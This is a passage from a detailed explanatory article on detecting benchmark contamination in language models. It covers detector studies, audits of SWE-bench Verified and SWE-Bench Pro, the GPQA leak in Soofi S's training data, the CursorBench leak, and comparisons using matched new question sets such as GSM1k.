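Contamination is harder to detect in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* tests ten detectors on models that the researchers contaminated themselves. The researchers trained the models on a random half of the questions in each of six benchmarks, with reasoning written by a stronger model. The other half served as controls, which meets Braun's requirement.

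The 10.8-point gain mentioned earlier comes from this study. In its main comparison, contaminated fine-tuning raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by 8.8 points, from 38.4% to 47.2%. The next table gives the average AUC of three detectors for that model, before and after further reinforcement learning on other problems. The last column gives the range for three finished reasoning models that the researchers contaminated in a final stage of training.

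| Detector | After contaminated fine-tuning | After further reinforcement learning | Finished models contaminated last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the question | 52.8% | 52.2% | 50.3–56.6% |
| Min-K% | 75.0% | 61.3% | 54.7–62.4% |
| Comparison with a reference model | 89.1% | 80.1% | 52.2–62.7% |

Comparison with a reference model worked best at first, but it requires a model trained on similar data without the test items. Reinforcement learning weakened this method and nearly all the other detectors by making the model more confident about questions it had never trained on, so they looked more like the leaked ones. The model's average score remained roughly 5 points above that of a clean model given the same further training, so it had not forgotten what it learned.

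The finished reasoning models showed a similar pattern. Their scores rose by up to 11.8 points, but their confidence rose about equally on both halves of each benchmark. They seem to have learned how to solve these kinds of question rather than memorised particular solutions. If so, detectors that look for a difference between seen and unseen items will find little. A test for a published human answer can measure the probability of that answer directly. The researchers assumed that an outside examiner would not have the reasoning used in training, so they instead measured the probabilities of responses that the contaminated models wrote themselves.

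### Preventing the model from working out the answer

Lan and colleagues address the problem of short answers by preventing the model from writing any reasoning. With an open model, they begin its response with the words that introduce the final answer, so it must write the answer next. With a commercial model, they can only instruct it to reply with the answer alone. A model should still do well if it has memorised the answer, but badly if it needs to work it out.

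Some models can do a lot of arithmetic without writing it down, so a correct answer alone is not evidence of memorisation. Lan and colleagues therefore write a second version of each question with different wording and numbers but the same steps. In their version of the book problem, Emily has 5 notebooks in a stack 15 inches high, with 90 pages to the inch. The answer is 270, so remembering the original answer, 160, does not help.

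They tried this on two mathematics models whose developers had confirmed training them on the training portions of MATH and GSM8K. GSM1k was the clean comparison because it appeared after both models' training cutoffs. The table shows how often the models answered correctly without reasoning.

| Model and questions | Original | Reworded, same numbers | Reworded, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
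| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K | 29.7% | 27.3% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1k | 23.3% | – | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1k | 16.0% | – | 18.3% |

The models did much better with the original numbers on the material they had trained on, but on GSM1k any advantage was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the advantage on the training material remained after rewording, which had greatly weakened the completion test. In a second experiment, Lan and colleagues fine-tuned two models on paraphrases of half a benchmark. The test detected contamination in that half and found little or no evidence of it in the other half.

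They express the result as a "contamination confidence" between 0.5 and 1. They first calculate p, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, and convert it into a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the result favours contamination. For p below about 0.37, the formulas are

Bayes factor = 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

confidence = Bayes factor / (Bayes factor + 1)

If p is 0.05, the Bayes factor is 2.46 and the confidence is 0.71. The name "confidence" is misleading. The first formula gives the greatest support for contamination that a result with this p-value could provide, and the second assumes that contamination was as likely as not before the test. The 0.71 is therefore an upper limit on the probability of contamination under that assumption. A confidence of 0.5 means that the test found no evidence of contamination, not that there is a 50% chance of it.

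The method works best for questions with numbers that researchers can change. It has no obvious equivalent for a doctor's reply or a translation, which have no separate reasoning to cut off. Lan and colleagues also expect that commercial models may become less willing to answer without reasoning.

### Looking for traces inside the model

With white-box access, researchers can look for signs of familiarity before the model writes anything. Braun's method, published in August 2026, trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish suspected test items from controls using the numbers that pass between the model's layers. Braun takes these numbers before the model reaches the answer. Otherwise the probe might detect whether the model can answer the question, which could differ between the two groups for reasons other than memorisation.

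Results from an earlier probe show how much the controls matter. Braun writes that Liu and colleagues reported an AUC of 69.8% on a collection whose seen and unseen texts came from different periods. They also tested the probe on models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated, using controls from the same dataset. In that test, the AUC was 54.0% for items with one copy in the corpus and 51.9% for items with two.

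Braun tries to remove the effect of differences in the text by training another probe on two groups of controls. Neither group was in the corpus, so anything that separates them must come from the text. Braun then subtracts this pattern from the result for the suspected items. The procedure worked well on simulated data but not on real models, because the correction varied too much with how the controls were divided. The correction's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the random variation in the test it was meant to improve.

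One result initially looked significant, with a p-value of 0.0075. When Braun accounted for the uncertainty in the correction, the p-value rose to 0.0745, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result was inconclusive. The method also failed to detect contamination in models that their makers had deliberately contaminated, so a negative result would be only weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

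### Auditing commercial models through their text

In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) take a different approach that needs only the model's text. They give a model the opening of a document and check whether it predicts the next token correctly, then repeat the test with extracts from three similar documents placed before the opening. The extracts usually help with new text, because they show what kind of writing is likely to follow, but they tend to interfere with recall of memorised text.

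The score is the share of changed predictions that became worse. In one patent that a small Pythia model had trained on, the extracts corrected 2 predictions and made 11 worse, for a score of 0.85 (11 out of 13). In a patent from 2025, they corrected 10 and made 1 worse, for a score of 0.09. Predictions change at only about a tenth of positions, so Lau and colleagues save queries by testing 16 tokens per document, chosen from words that also occur in the extracts.

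On 11 open models with known training data, the method separated seen datasets from unseen ones with an average AUC of 95.2%. Min-K% scored 59.9% on the same task, and three other black-box methods scored between 56.2% and 73.2%. The unseen datasets were all newer than the models, which Lau and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. They argue that a change of topic would not easily explain why relevant extracts make predictions worse. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't replace properly matched controls.

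The score also applies to a dataset as a whole, and Lau and colleagues describe it as a measure of how similar the dataset is to the training corpus. They avoid comparing training and held-back portions of the same source because these share so many phrases. The r/AskDocs replies might therefore score high because the model had trained on other posts from the forum, even if it had not trained on the 195 exchanges used in the comparison with ChatGPT.

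The researchers then audited five commercially available models, using at most 3,200 queries for each dataset. The method failed on Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the document and produced the expected token at only about 1% of positions. Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models continued the text, but datasets they had probably trained on scored close to new material from 2026. On all five models, MMLU scored no higher than the new material. This doesn't show that the models weren't trained on MMLU, because a strong model predicts so much of an ordinary text correctly that it leaves few errors for the extracts to correct. The method also requires the tester to write the start of the model's response, which some companies no longer allow for newer models.

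### Answers that leaked in another language

A model can also learn a reference answer from a translation, even if the original wording was never in its corpus. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on English training questions plus 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the MMLU test in Arabic, then tested them on the English version. Accuracy rose with the amount of Arabic exposure in all four models. Between no exposure and full exposure, it increased from 57.7% to 69.0% for Mistral and from 33.2% to 43.1% for Llama, but only from 55.3% to 58.1% for Qwen.

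Min-K%++, a refined version of Min-K%, never reached an AUC above 44% on the English questions. The hidden-option test did little better. In this test, Abbas and colleagues shuffled the options, hid a wrong one and checked whether the model referred to the hidden option's original position. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Llama was right 64.5% of the time after training on half the translated test, but only 45.6% after training on all of it. Qwen never did noticeably better than guessing, and Mistral was almost always wrong.

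Abbas and colleagues propose asking each question in English, Arabic and French and counting how often the model chooses the same option in all three. For Qwen, this share rose from 9.0% without exposure to 79.9% after training on half the translated test. However, a model that always chose the first option would score 100% without any knowledge of the answers. Mistral's accuracy rose the most of the four models, yet its answers became only slightly more consistent. They therefore treat consistency as a warning sign, not as a test of whether the model trained on the answers.

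The accuracy gains don't measure memorisation alone either, because the exposed models also had more practice with questions of that type. On XQuAD, a reading test that supplies the passage containing the answer, exposure raised some models' scores and lowered others.

### How reliable the detectors are overall

Several reviews have reached discouraging conclusions. *Are LLM Benchmarks Already Contaminated?* (Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) reviewed 55 studies. According to Landgrebe and Smith's summary, it found that no existing detection method is consistently reliable across different kinds of contamination, levels of access and stages of training.

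*Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers and found eight kinds of assumption behind the detectors. It tested three of these on pretraining data and found that methods relying on them could do about as badly as random guessing. *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs* (Mathis, 2025) found that none of the techniques it tested could reliably pick out mathematics problems that had leaked naturally during pretraining, and that combining the techniques didn't help much.

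Detection methods also give conflicting results. Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024), in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, applied five methods to GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 on eight benchmarks. The methods gave inconsistent results about which of the newer benchmarks were contaminated.

These results are unsurprising, because accidental leaks often involve a single copy or a paraphrase, and both leave weaker traces than many exact copies.

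### Whether a test can prove training use

Lau and colleagues accept, partly on the basis of 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues, that black-box evidence alone cannot prove that a developer trained on particular data. The false positive rate is hard to establish because it depends on how the same model would have scored without the text in its training, which outsiders cannot observe for a commercial model. Control texts are an adequate substitute only if exposure during training is the sole difference between them and the suspected texts.

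This objection is strong against calling a single text "seen" on the basis of a high Min-K% score, but weaker against tests that create their own comparison. In the item-order test, the shuffled files show how the model treats orders it did not train on. When researchers plant randomly chosen items in the training data and withhold others, the withheld items show how the model treats items it did not train on. If a model reproduces a long, unusual human text word for word, coincidence is very unlikely even on a generous estimate. The copy still does not show where the model learned the text, which may have been a quotation on another website rather than the benchmark's own files.

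The certainty needed also depends on the decision. Accusing a developer of deliberately training on a test requires strong proof, including evidence of intent, which none of these methods can supply. Someone choosing between two models needs less proof. If one can recite many of the benchmark's human answers, that is reason enough to compare the two on new questions, even though the recitation doesn't show how much the leak raised the model's score.

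## Documented cases in coding and science benchmarks

Programmers do much of their work in public, so coding benchmarks have produced some of the best-documented cases of contamination. SWE-bench, published in 2023, takes its 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task pairs a problem reported by a user (an "issue") with the proposed code change (a "pull request") that resolved it.

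A model receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests then check the result. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone, while others check that nothing else has broken. The benchmark doesn't compare the model's code directly with the gold patch, but programmers wrote the tests to check that patch, so passing them sometimes requires details that only the patch contains.

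In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks it selected from 1,699 that software engineers had reviewed. Developers soon used it as a standard measure when they announced new models.

Every gold patch was public before the benchmark existed. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) examined six bug-fixing benchmarks and found over 85% of their source projects in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. More than half of the patches were still present in their projects. Model developers prefer to train on recent copies of a program so that their models learn its current version, which makes the training data more likely to include these patches.

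### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI had investigated whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

One reason to suspect contamination was that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In a task from Django, a framework for building websites, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which is not explicitly requested in the issue. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", and decided to include it because the hidden tests would check for new behaviour.

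OpenAI attributes this knowledge to Django's release notes, which describe what changed in each version. There is no source in the reasoning, and GPT-5.2 could also have learned about the parameter from later code. Either way, it could have gained an advantage without training on the benchmark or the pull request. Knowing about `edit_only` is useful to anyone building websites with Django, but the task is supposed to measure whether a model can add a feature that doesn't exist yet.

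To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, the issue, the gold patch and the tests. It had 15 turns to extract details from the other model, and could change its approach after each reply or write the opening words of the next one. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. When it rated the contamination "strong", another judge checked whether GPT-5 had revealed too much to the other model. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the strong examples they published, one for each model.

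One task involves the Django method that checks a user's login details. GPT-5 gave GPT-5.2 the task's ID and part of the issue, a complaint about a database query that runs when the username is missing. GPT-5.2 named the right file and method and proposed stopping early `if username is None or password is None`. The gold patch contains exactly this condition, though the prompt did not mention the password.

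OpenAI describes the reply as the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the condition in a different place. Some websites identify users by email address instead of username, and the method already looks for this alternative when the username is missing. The gold patch checks the condition after that lookup, while GPT-5.2's version checks it before and would therefore reject a login that supplied only an email address and a password. GPT-5.2 labelled its code "approximate". The matching condition suggests memorisation, but a programmer who knew Django might also think of it, since a login needs both a name and a password.

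The second task comes from Astropy, a software library for astronomers. GPT-5 told Claude Opus 4.5 that the fix had stopped an automatic conversion of certain data, and asked for the code involved. Opus quoted, word for word, a two-line comment and the four lines of code below it, all of which the gold patch deletes. This is strong evidence that Opus trained on Astropy's code, but much weaker evidence that it had memorised the solution. The lines were in Astropy before the fix, so Opus could have learned them from any old copy of the library, and a model taking the test is given them as part of the old code.

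The third task concerns Django's rule for valid usernames, which accidentally allowed a username to end with a line break. The fix prevents this by replacing the `$` at the end of two patterns with `\Z`. GPT-5 gave Gemini 3 Flash only the task's ID. Gemini replied with both changed patterns, the right file and the right line numbers, but got the issue's title slightly wrong.

This is the most convincing of the three examples, because nothing in the prompt pointed to usernames. Later copies of Django contain the new patterns, but the code alone would not connect them with that task's ID. Gemini had probably trained on the pull request, a discussion of it or a copy of the benchmark.

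### How much the audit establishes

OpenAI questioned the models about all 500 tasks and reported that every model could reproduce the gold patch or specific details of the issue for some tasks. It did not publish how many tasks each model had memorised.

The audit also has no control set. GPT-5 had the answer and 15 attempts to elicit it from the other model, so it may sometimes have steered that model towards the answer, despite the second judge. OpenAI could have run the same procedure on bugs that programmers fixed after the models' training cutoffs. Any "strong" ratings on those bugs would have come from steering or good guesses.

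OpenAI concludes that scores on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure during training, but it does not estimate how much exposure raised any model's score. The closest it comes to an estimate is the 31 nearly impossible tasks, which make up 6.2% of the benchmark. Leaked knowledge of these tasks could therefore account for at most 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's score, and possibly less, because a model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement. Leaks on ordinary tasks could add more points.

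In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured leakage in other models. Human experts revealed each issue to a model one piece at a time, without showing it any code, and compared its replies with the hidden patch and tests. Every model showed some evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled actual content from the patch or the tests on more than 18%.

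The 65% includes tasks for which a model named only the right file or function, which it might guess from general knowledge of the project. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a comparison by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench, but also up to 53% of the time for projects outside it. A count without such a comparison probably includes many correct guesses.

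Chen and colleagues also disguised the projects by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it without changing what it did. A Django component called `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The models' success rate on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. On tasks newer than the models, the same changes did not lower the success rate, although the models needed more steps.

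Familiarity therefore seems to have raised the scores on SWE-bench Verified, but the models may have been familiar with the projects rather than the fixes. Django has years of public code and discussion, and a model trained on this material would navigate the project more easily even if its training data did not include the gold patch.

Wu and colleagues do not compare a model's patch with the gold patch, because they consider the comparison unreliable in both directions. A model can work out a similar patch from the issue, or remember how a fix works and write it differently. The second possibility weakens an inference in *SWE Atlas* (2026), which presents a newer set of coding tasks. The paper reports that successful solutions bore little resemblance to the gold patches and treats this as a sign that the models wrote them independently.

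Wu and colleagues first test whether a model can complete unusual snippets that recur within a project. Success suggests that the model trained on the project. They then check whether the task's fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. If both are true, they count the task as contaminated. On three open models with known training data, this method had an AUC of about 90%.

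They then removed the contaminated tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On tasks rated at one to four hours of work, the success rates of the ten leading entries fell by more than a fifth (for example, from 50% to below 40%). But the remaining tasks may also have been harder, because many had fixes that programmers later replaced, which may happen more often in complicated code. Earlier audits that compared flagged and unflagged items have the same weakness.

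### Faulty tests

OpenAI's other reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified was that many of its tests reject correct solutions. Such tests usually lower scores, whereas contamination usually raises them. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required the fix to be written in one particular way. For example, the tests for a task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so the tests reject a correct fix that uses any other. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the issue did not describe. A pull request for SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs in one function, and the tests check all three, but the model receives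 a description of only one.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If these were impossible without inside knowledge, an uncontaminated model could score at most 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% that the best models had already reached.

Faulty tests also make memorisation more valuable. A model that has never trained on the pylint fix can pass only if it guesses the name `get_annotation`, while a model that trained on a later copy of the program may have memorised it. This advantage grows with the number of unstated details a test requires.

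Some tasks include their own solutions. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a 2024 study by Aleithan and colleagues, who found that the issue or its comments already contained the solution for 32.67% of successful SWE-bench patches. A model can copy such a solution without remembering it from training.

### Why OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It had also questioned models about SWE-Bench Pro and found fewer and milder signs of contamination. No model reproduced a complete gold patch word for word. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, five months after making it, as Ganhotra (2026) recounts in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

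The reason was broken tasks, not leaked answers. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents examined these in detail, a researcher reviewed their findings, and OpenAI classed 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and the total was 249 (34.1%).

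Some tests were too strict, some instructions left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour, and some tests were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI's engineers considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks and other faults the main problem in another 24.7%. The best model failed only 19.7% of the tasks, so it must have passed some that the engineers considered broken for reasons other than weak tests. The audit does not establish whether the model inferred the missing requirements from the surrounding code, guessed them or remembered them.

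SWE-Bench Pro may also be contaminated. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI mentioned evidence of memorisation on this benchmark when it announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Anthropic disclosed in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks had flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench. Ganhotra also objects that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task in either audit, so other researchers cannot exclude the rejected tasks and recalculate scores.

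### GPQA Diamond in an open training corpus

A publicly funded German consortium built the language model Soofi S for German and English and published most of its training data. The data included QA-base, a collection of paraphrased benchmark questions. In July 2026, shortly after the release, outsiders found that QA-base contained paraphrases of questions from GPQA, including the GPQA Diamond set, in English and machine-translated German.

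Droste, Fitzek and colleagues confirmed the leak and explained its cause in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). They had meant QA-base to contain only paraphrases of the training portions of 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training portion. Its makers released all the test questions as a single set, and Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, labels such a set "train" by default. The QA-base developers' software selected data by label, so it included the whole test.

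The developers accepted responsibility and checked the rest of QA-base. They found three more benchmarks included by the same mistake (TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks), but had not reported scores on any of them. They deleted their GPQA Diamond results, recalculated without GPQA the average scores of all the models in their comparison, and released a corrected version of QA-base. These steps do not change what Soofi S has already learned, so the developers named all four benchmarks to warn anyone else who tests it.

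During the phase of training that included QA-base, the model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%. The developers tracked its scores but noticed nothing unusual, because the rise was gradual and other scores were rising too. The model's score rose by 18.3 points on HumanEval, the set of Python exercises, and by 9.0 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data for that phase.

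Droste and colleagues describe the result as slow inflation that looks just like real improvement. They did not train a second model without the leaked questions, so their figures don't establish any inflation. The leak could account for most of the 11.1 points or none of them. Still, the case shows that a developer cannot rely on a sudden jump in a score to reveal contamination.

For future models, the developers will check each dataset against a list of portions approved for training, based on the benchmark's original publication. This check would have prevented the mistake. They will also search the final training data for n-gram overlap with their tests, but such searches often miss paraphrases like the leaked questions.

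### Grok 4.5 and the code behind CursorBench

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, built CursorBench from its own engineers' work. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), a commentary on the benchmark, explains that the engineers record what they ask an AI agent to do and the code changes they finally submit. The requests become the tasks and the submitted changes the reference answers, although an AI grader can accept other solutions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (March 2026) described the benchmark as "completely avoiding train-set contamination" because the tasks did not come from public code.

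Four months later, Cursor released Grok 4.5, which it had trained jointly with SpaceXAI. In a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of its own codebase. Cursor acknowledged that this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench but added that "the exact impact is unclear". It left out the model's CursorBench score and removed the snapshot from the training data for future models.

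A snapshot of the code would normally give reference-only exposure. The number of leaked answers depends on the snapshot's date, which Cursor does not give. The snapshot would include a task's reference answer if the engineers had already made the change that solved it. For later tasks, it would include only the surrounding code, which could still help a model find the right files.

A model is also less likely to recall a complete solution on CursorBench than on SWE-bench, because the median CursorBench task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. A model could still benefit from remembering part of a change, such as the name of a new function or the file that contains it.

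By December 2026, Cursor's leaderboard included Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 but not Grok 4.5. Cursor had also added new types of task. Its list of changes does not mention removing any old ones, so outsiders cannot tell whether tasks from the leaked code are still in use.

### What made each case discoverable

The SWE-bench leaks were discoverable because the gold patches are public. Anyone who can query a model can compare its output with them, even if the developer keeps the training data secret. However, a match isn't enough to determine where the model learned the patch.

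Outsiders could trace the leak in Soofi S to a mislabelled dataset because they had the training data. Most developers of open models release only the parameters. If Droste and colleagues had done the same, outsiders would have had to look for the leak by testing the finished model. They would probably have failed, because detectors have a poor record on paraphrases. The developers themselves had missed the leak, although they had both the data and the model.

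Outsiders could not use either approach with Grok 4.5, because they had neither the CursorBench tasks nor the training data. They know about the leak only because Cursor disclosed it. The benchmark was private, so web crawlers could not collect it, but it still leaked when a company trained a model on its own code.

Known cases are a poor guide to which developers have the worst contamination, because a company that publishes its training data or admits a mistake is more likely to be caught than one that does neither.

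## Comparing scores on old, new and reworded questions

Without the training data or an admission from the developer, outsiders can still compare a model's score on a public benchmark with its score on new questions of the same kind that it can't have trained on. They treat a lower score on the new questions as a sign that the model was exposed to the benchmark. This method needs only the model's answers, so it works on commercial models. It also estimates how much the exposure changed the benchmark score, which a test for memorised text does not.

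### What the gap measures

The gap between the two scores has two parts:

score on old questions − score on new questions = exposure effect + difference in difficulty

The difference in difficulty is how much better the model would have done on the old questions than on the new ones if it had trained on neither. Researchers try to make this difference zero, or measure it with a second model that is too old to have trained on the benchmark. Suppose a recent model gets 85% of the old questions right and 75% of the new ones, while the older model gets 62% and 58%. The old questions seem to be 4 points easier, which would leave 6 points of the recent model's 10-point gap to be explained by exposure.

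This assumes that harder questions lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful if one model is much stronger. *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a primary school pupil who sits two mathematics exams. One covers the whole school curriculum, and the other replaces the last few years of it with university material. The pupil would score about the same on both, because they could not answer any of the questions that differ. For the same reason, a weak older model can score about the same on two tests even when one is harder.

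### GSM1k, a twin of GSM8K

The best-known comparison of this kind uses GSM1k, a set of 1,205 school mathematics problems commissioned by the data company Scale AI. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) report in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* that people wrote the problems without help from language models. Each writer received three GSM8K problems and had to write new ones that took the same number of steps to solve. In one new problem, Lee buys six shares at $40 each, and the solver must find the selling price per share that gives him a total profit of $24.

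The writers produced 2,108 problems. Other people solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and Scale AI discarded those where the two answers differed, leaving 1,419. After a quality audit, the company removed more problems so that the remaining answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K.

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the two sets were equally hard. People who had not written any of the problems tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of a group of five, and succeeded 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. If anything, the new set was slightly easier, although a test with so few people could miss a modest difference. Two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, did about equally well on both sets, but they are so weak that the objection about the school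 pupil applies to them.

In tests between April and July 2024, some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Phi and Mistral models of almost every size had a gap, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models had little or none. Even models with large gaps could solve many new problems. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but still answered more than half of its questions correctly.

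The leading models may have avoided a gap because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because they could solve the problems without recalling them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Memorisation could also have added little to the best models' scores, which were already above 95% on GSM8K.

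Contamination is probably not the only cause of the gaps. If it were, the models that assigned the highest probability to the text of GSM8K should have had the largest gaps, but the correlation between probability and gap was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, a model trained partly on synthetic data, had one of the largest gaps but did not assign the text an especially high probability. The Llemma models, whose training data contained a few GSM8K problems, assigned the text a very high probability but had almost no gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collect training data that resembles the benchmark, or release whichever version of a model scores best on it, either of which could raise the GSM8K score without any leaked answers.

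GSM1k is less useful for testing today's models. Scale AI promised to publish it by June 2025, so a model trained since then may have trained on both GSM1k and GSM8k.

### Rebuilding part of TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. Haimes and colleagues wrote new questions to match part of its misconceptions section. The benchmark's makers had selected some of the original questions because an early version of GPT-3 got them wrong. Haimes and colleagues left these out, since that version is no longer available and nobody can select new questions in the same way.

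They required the new set to pass four tests:

- Three models older than TruthfulQA had to do about equally well on both sets. Their scores differed by 1.2 to 3.3 points.
- A small language model, BERT, had to be unable to tell the sets apart after training on examples of each. It was right 53.7% of the time, against 50% by guessing.
- People had to be unable to pick the new question out of three. They succeeded in 31.3% of 230 attempts, slightly less often than by guessing.
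- The questions in the new set had to resemble one another about as closely as those in the old set, according to embeddings.

Some of the 20 models tested scored as much as 16 points lower on the new questions. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. When Deng and colleagues had asked these three models to fill in hidden options from TruthfulQA, Mistral 7B gave the most exact matches and GPT-3.5 the fewest, the reverse of the order above. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the size of the gap evidently doesn't follow directly from how much of the test a model can recite.

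Passing the four tests does not prove that the two sets are equally hard, so Haimes and colleagues go too far when they argue that any significant gap must come from "evaluation gaming", by which they mean anything that raises a benchmark score above a model's practical ability. For two of the three older models, the uncertainty in the difficulty check was 7 to 8 points, not much less than GPT-4's whole gap. A second set also has to avoid the well-known misconceptions already used in TruthfulQA, so it may end up with more obscure ones. A strong model could do worse on these even if it had never trained on TruthfulQA.

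The same researchers applied their tests to the 50 GSM1k problems that were public at the time, and BERT distinguished them from GSM8K problems slightly but significantly better than chance. A classifier can pick up on names or phrasing that don't affect a model's ability to solve the problems, so this result doesn't mean that the GSM1k problems are harder.

Among the leading models of 2024, GPT and Claude models had a score gap on TruthfulQA but almost none on GSM1k. One plausible reason is that a model can work out the answer to an unfamiliar maths problem but has to know already whether a popular belief is false, so memorised answers would raise scores more on TruthfulQA.

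### Questions from before and after the cutoff

Writing a matched set takes a lot of work. An easier method is to use regularly published questions and compare a model's scores on those from before and after its training cutoff. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) does this for programming, and keeps adding new problems so that evaluators can always test a model on some that are newer than its training data. The paper reports that the benchmark can detect contamination, and that some models may be overfitted to HumanEval, meaning they do better on it than their general programming ability would predict.

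Testing several models with different cutoffs helps to separate exposure from difficulty. If the problems became harder in September, every model's score should fall then. If exposure is responsible, each model's score should fall around its own cutoff. It is harder to rule out that a score fell because newer questions depend on newer facts, since a model's knowledge of the world also ends at its cutoff. This is a serious problem for a medical question that depends on a drug approved last year, but matters little for a puzzle about sorting numbers.

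The *New England Journal of Medicine* has long published difficult real cases with their final diagnoses, which gives medicine a source of dated questions. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO and 15 ordinary models on 304 of these cases from 2017 to 2025. Each system started with a few sentences about the patient and had to ask questions and order tests. One language model supplied the findings from the case file, and another compared the system's final diagnosis with the published one.

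The team hid the 56 newest cases from its developers until they had settled on a design. OpenAI's o3 model correctly diagnosed 78.6% of all 304 cases, and the most accurate version of MAI-DxO, which is built on o3, correctly diagnosed 85.5%. The AI systems tended to do better on the newest cases than on the full set. Nori and colleagues conclude that memorisation did not drive the results.

This is reasonable evidence against a very large effect, but the models may have seen some of the new cases in training. One caption describes the new cases as "provably outside the training corpora", while the main text says only that most of them appeared after the models' cutoffs. If the models trained on any that appeared earlier, the gap would shrink. For example, if exposure adds 20 points to a model's accuracy, and the model trained on all the older cases and 16 of the 56 new ones, the measured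 gap would be about 14 points instead of 20.

The newest cases may also have been easier. With only 56 of them, chance alone could move the accuracy gap between them and the other 248 by about 12 points in either direction for a system that is right about 80% of the time.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model* (2024) has the same limitation. It tested o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model, on 143 cases from the journal. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 87 of 109 cases (79.8%) from before its pretraining cutoff and 25 of 34 later ones (73.5%). The study found no significant difference (p = 0.59). But with so few later cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 10 points lower on the earlier cases to 23 points higher, so the study can't rule out a substantial exposure effect.

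### Why a cutoff date can mislead

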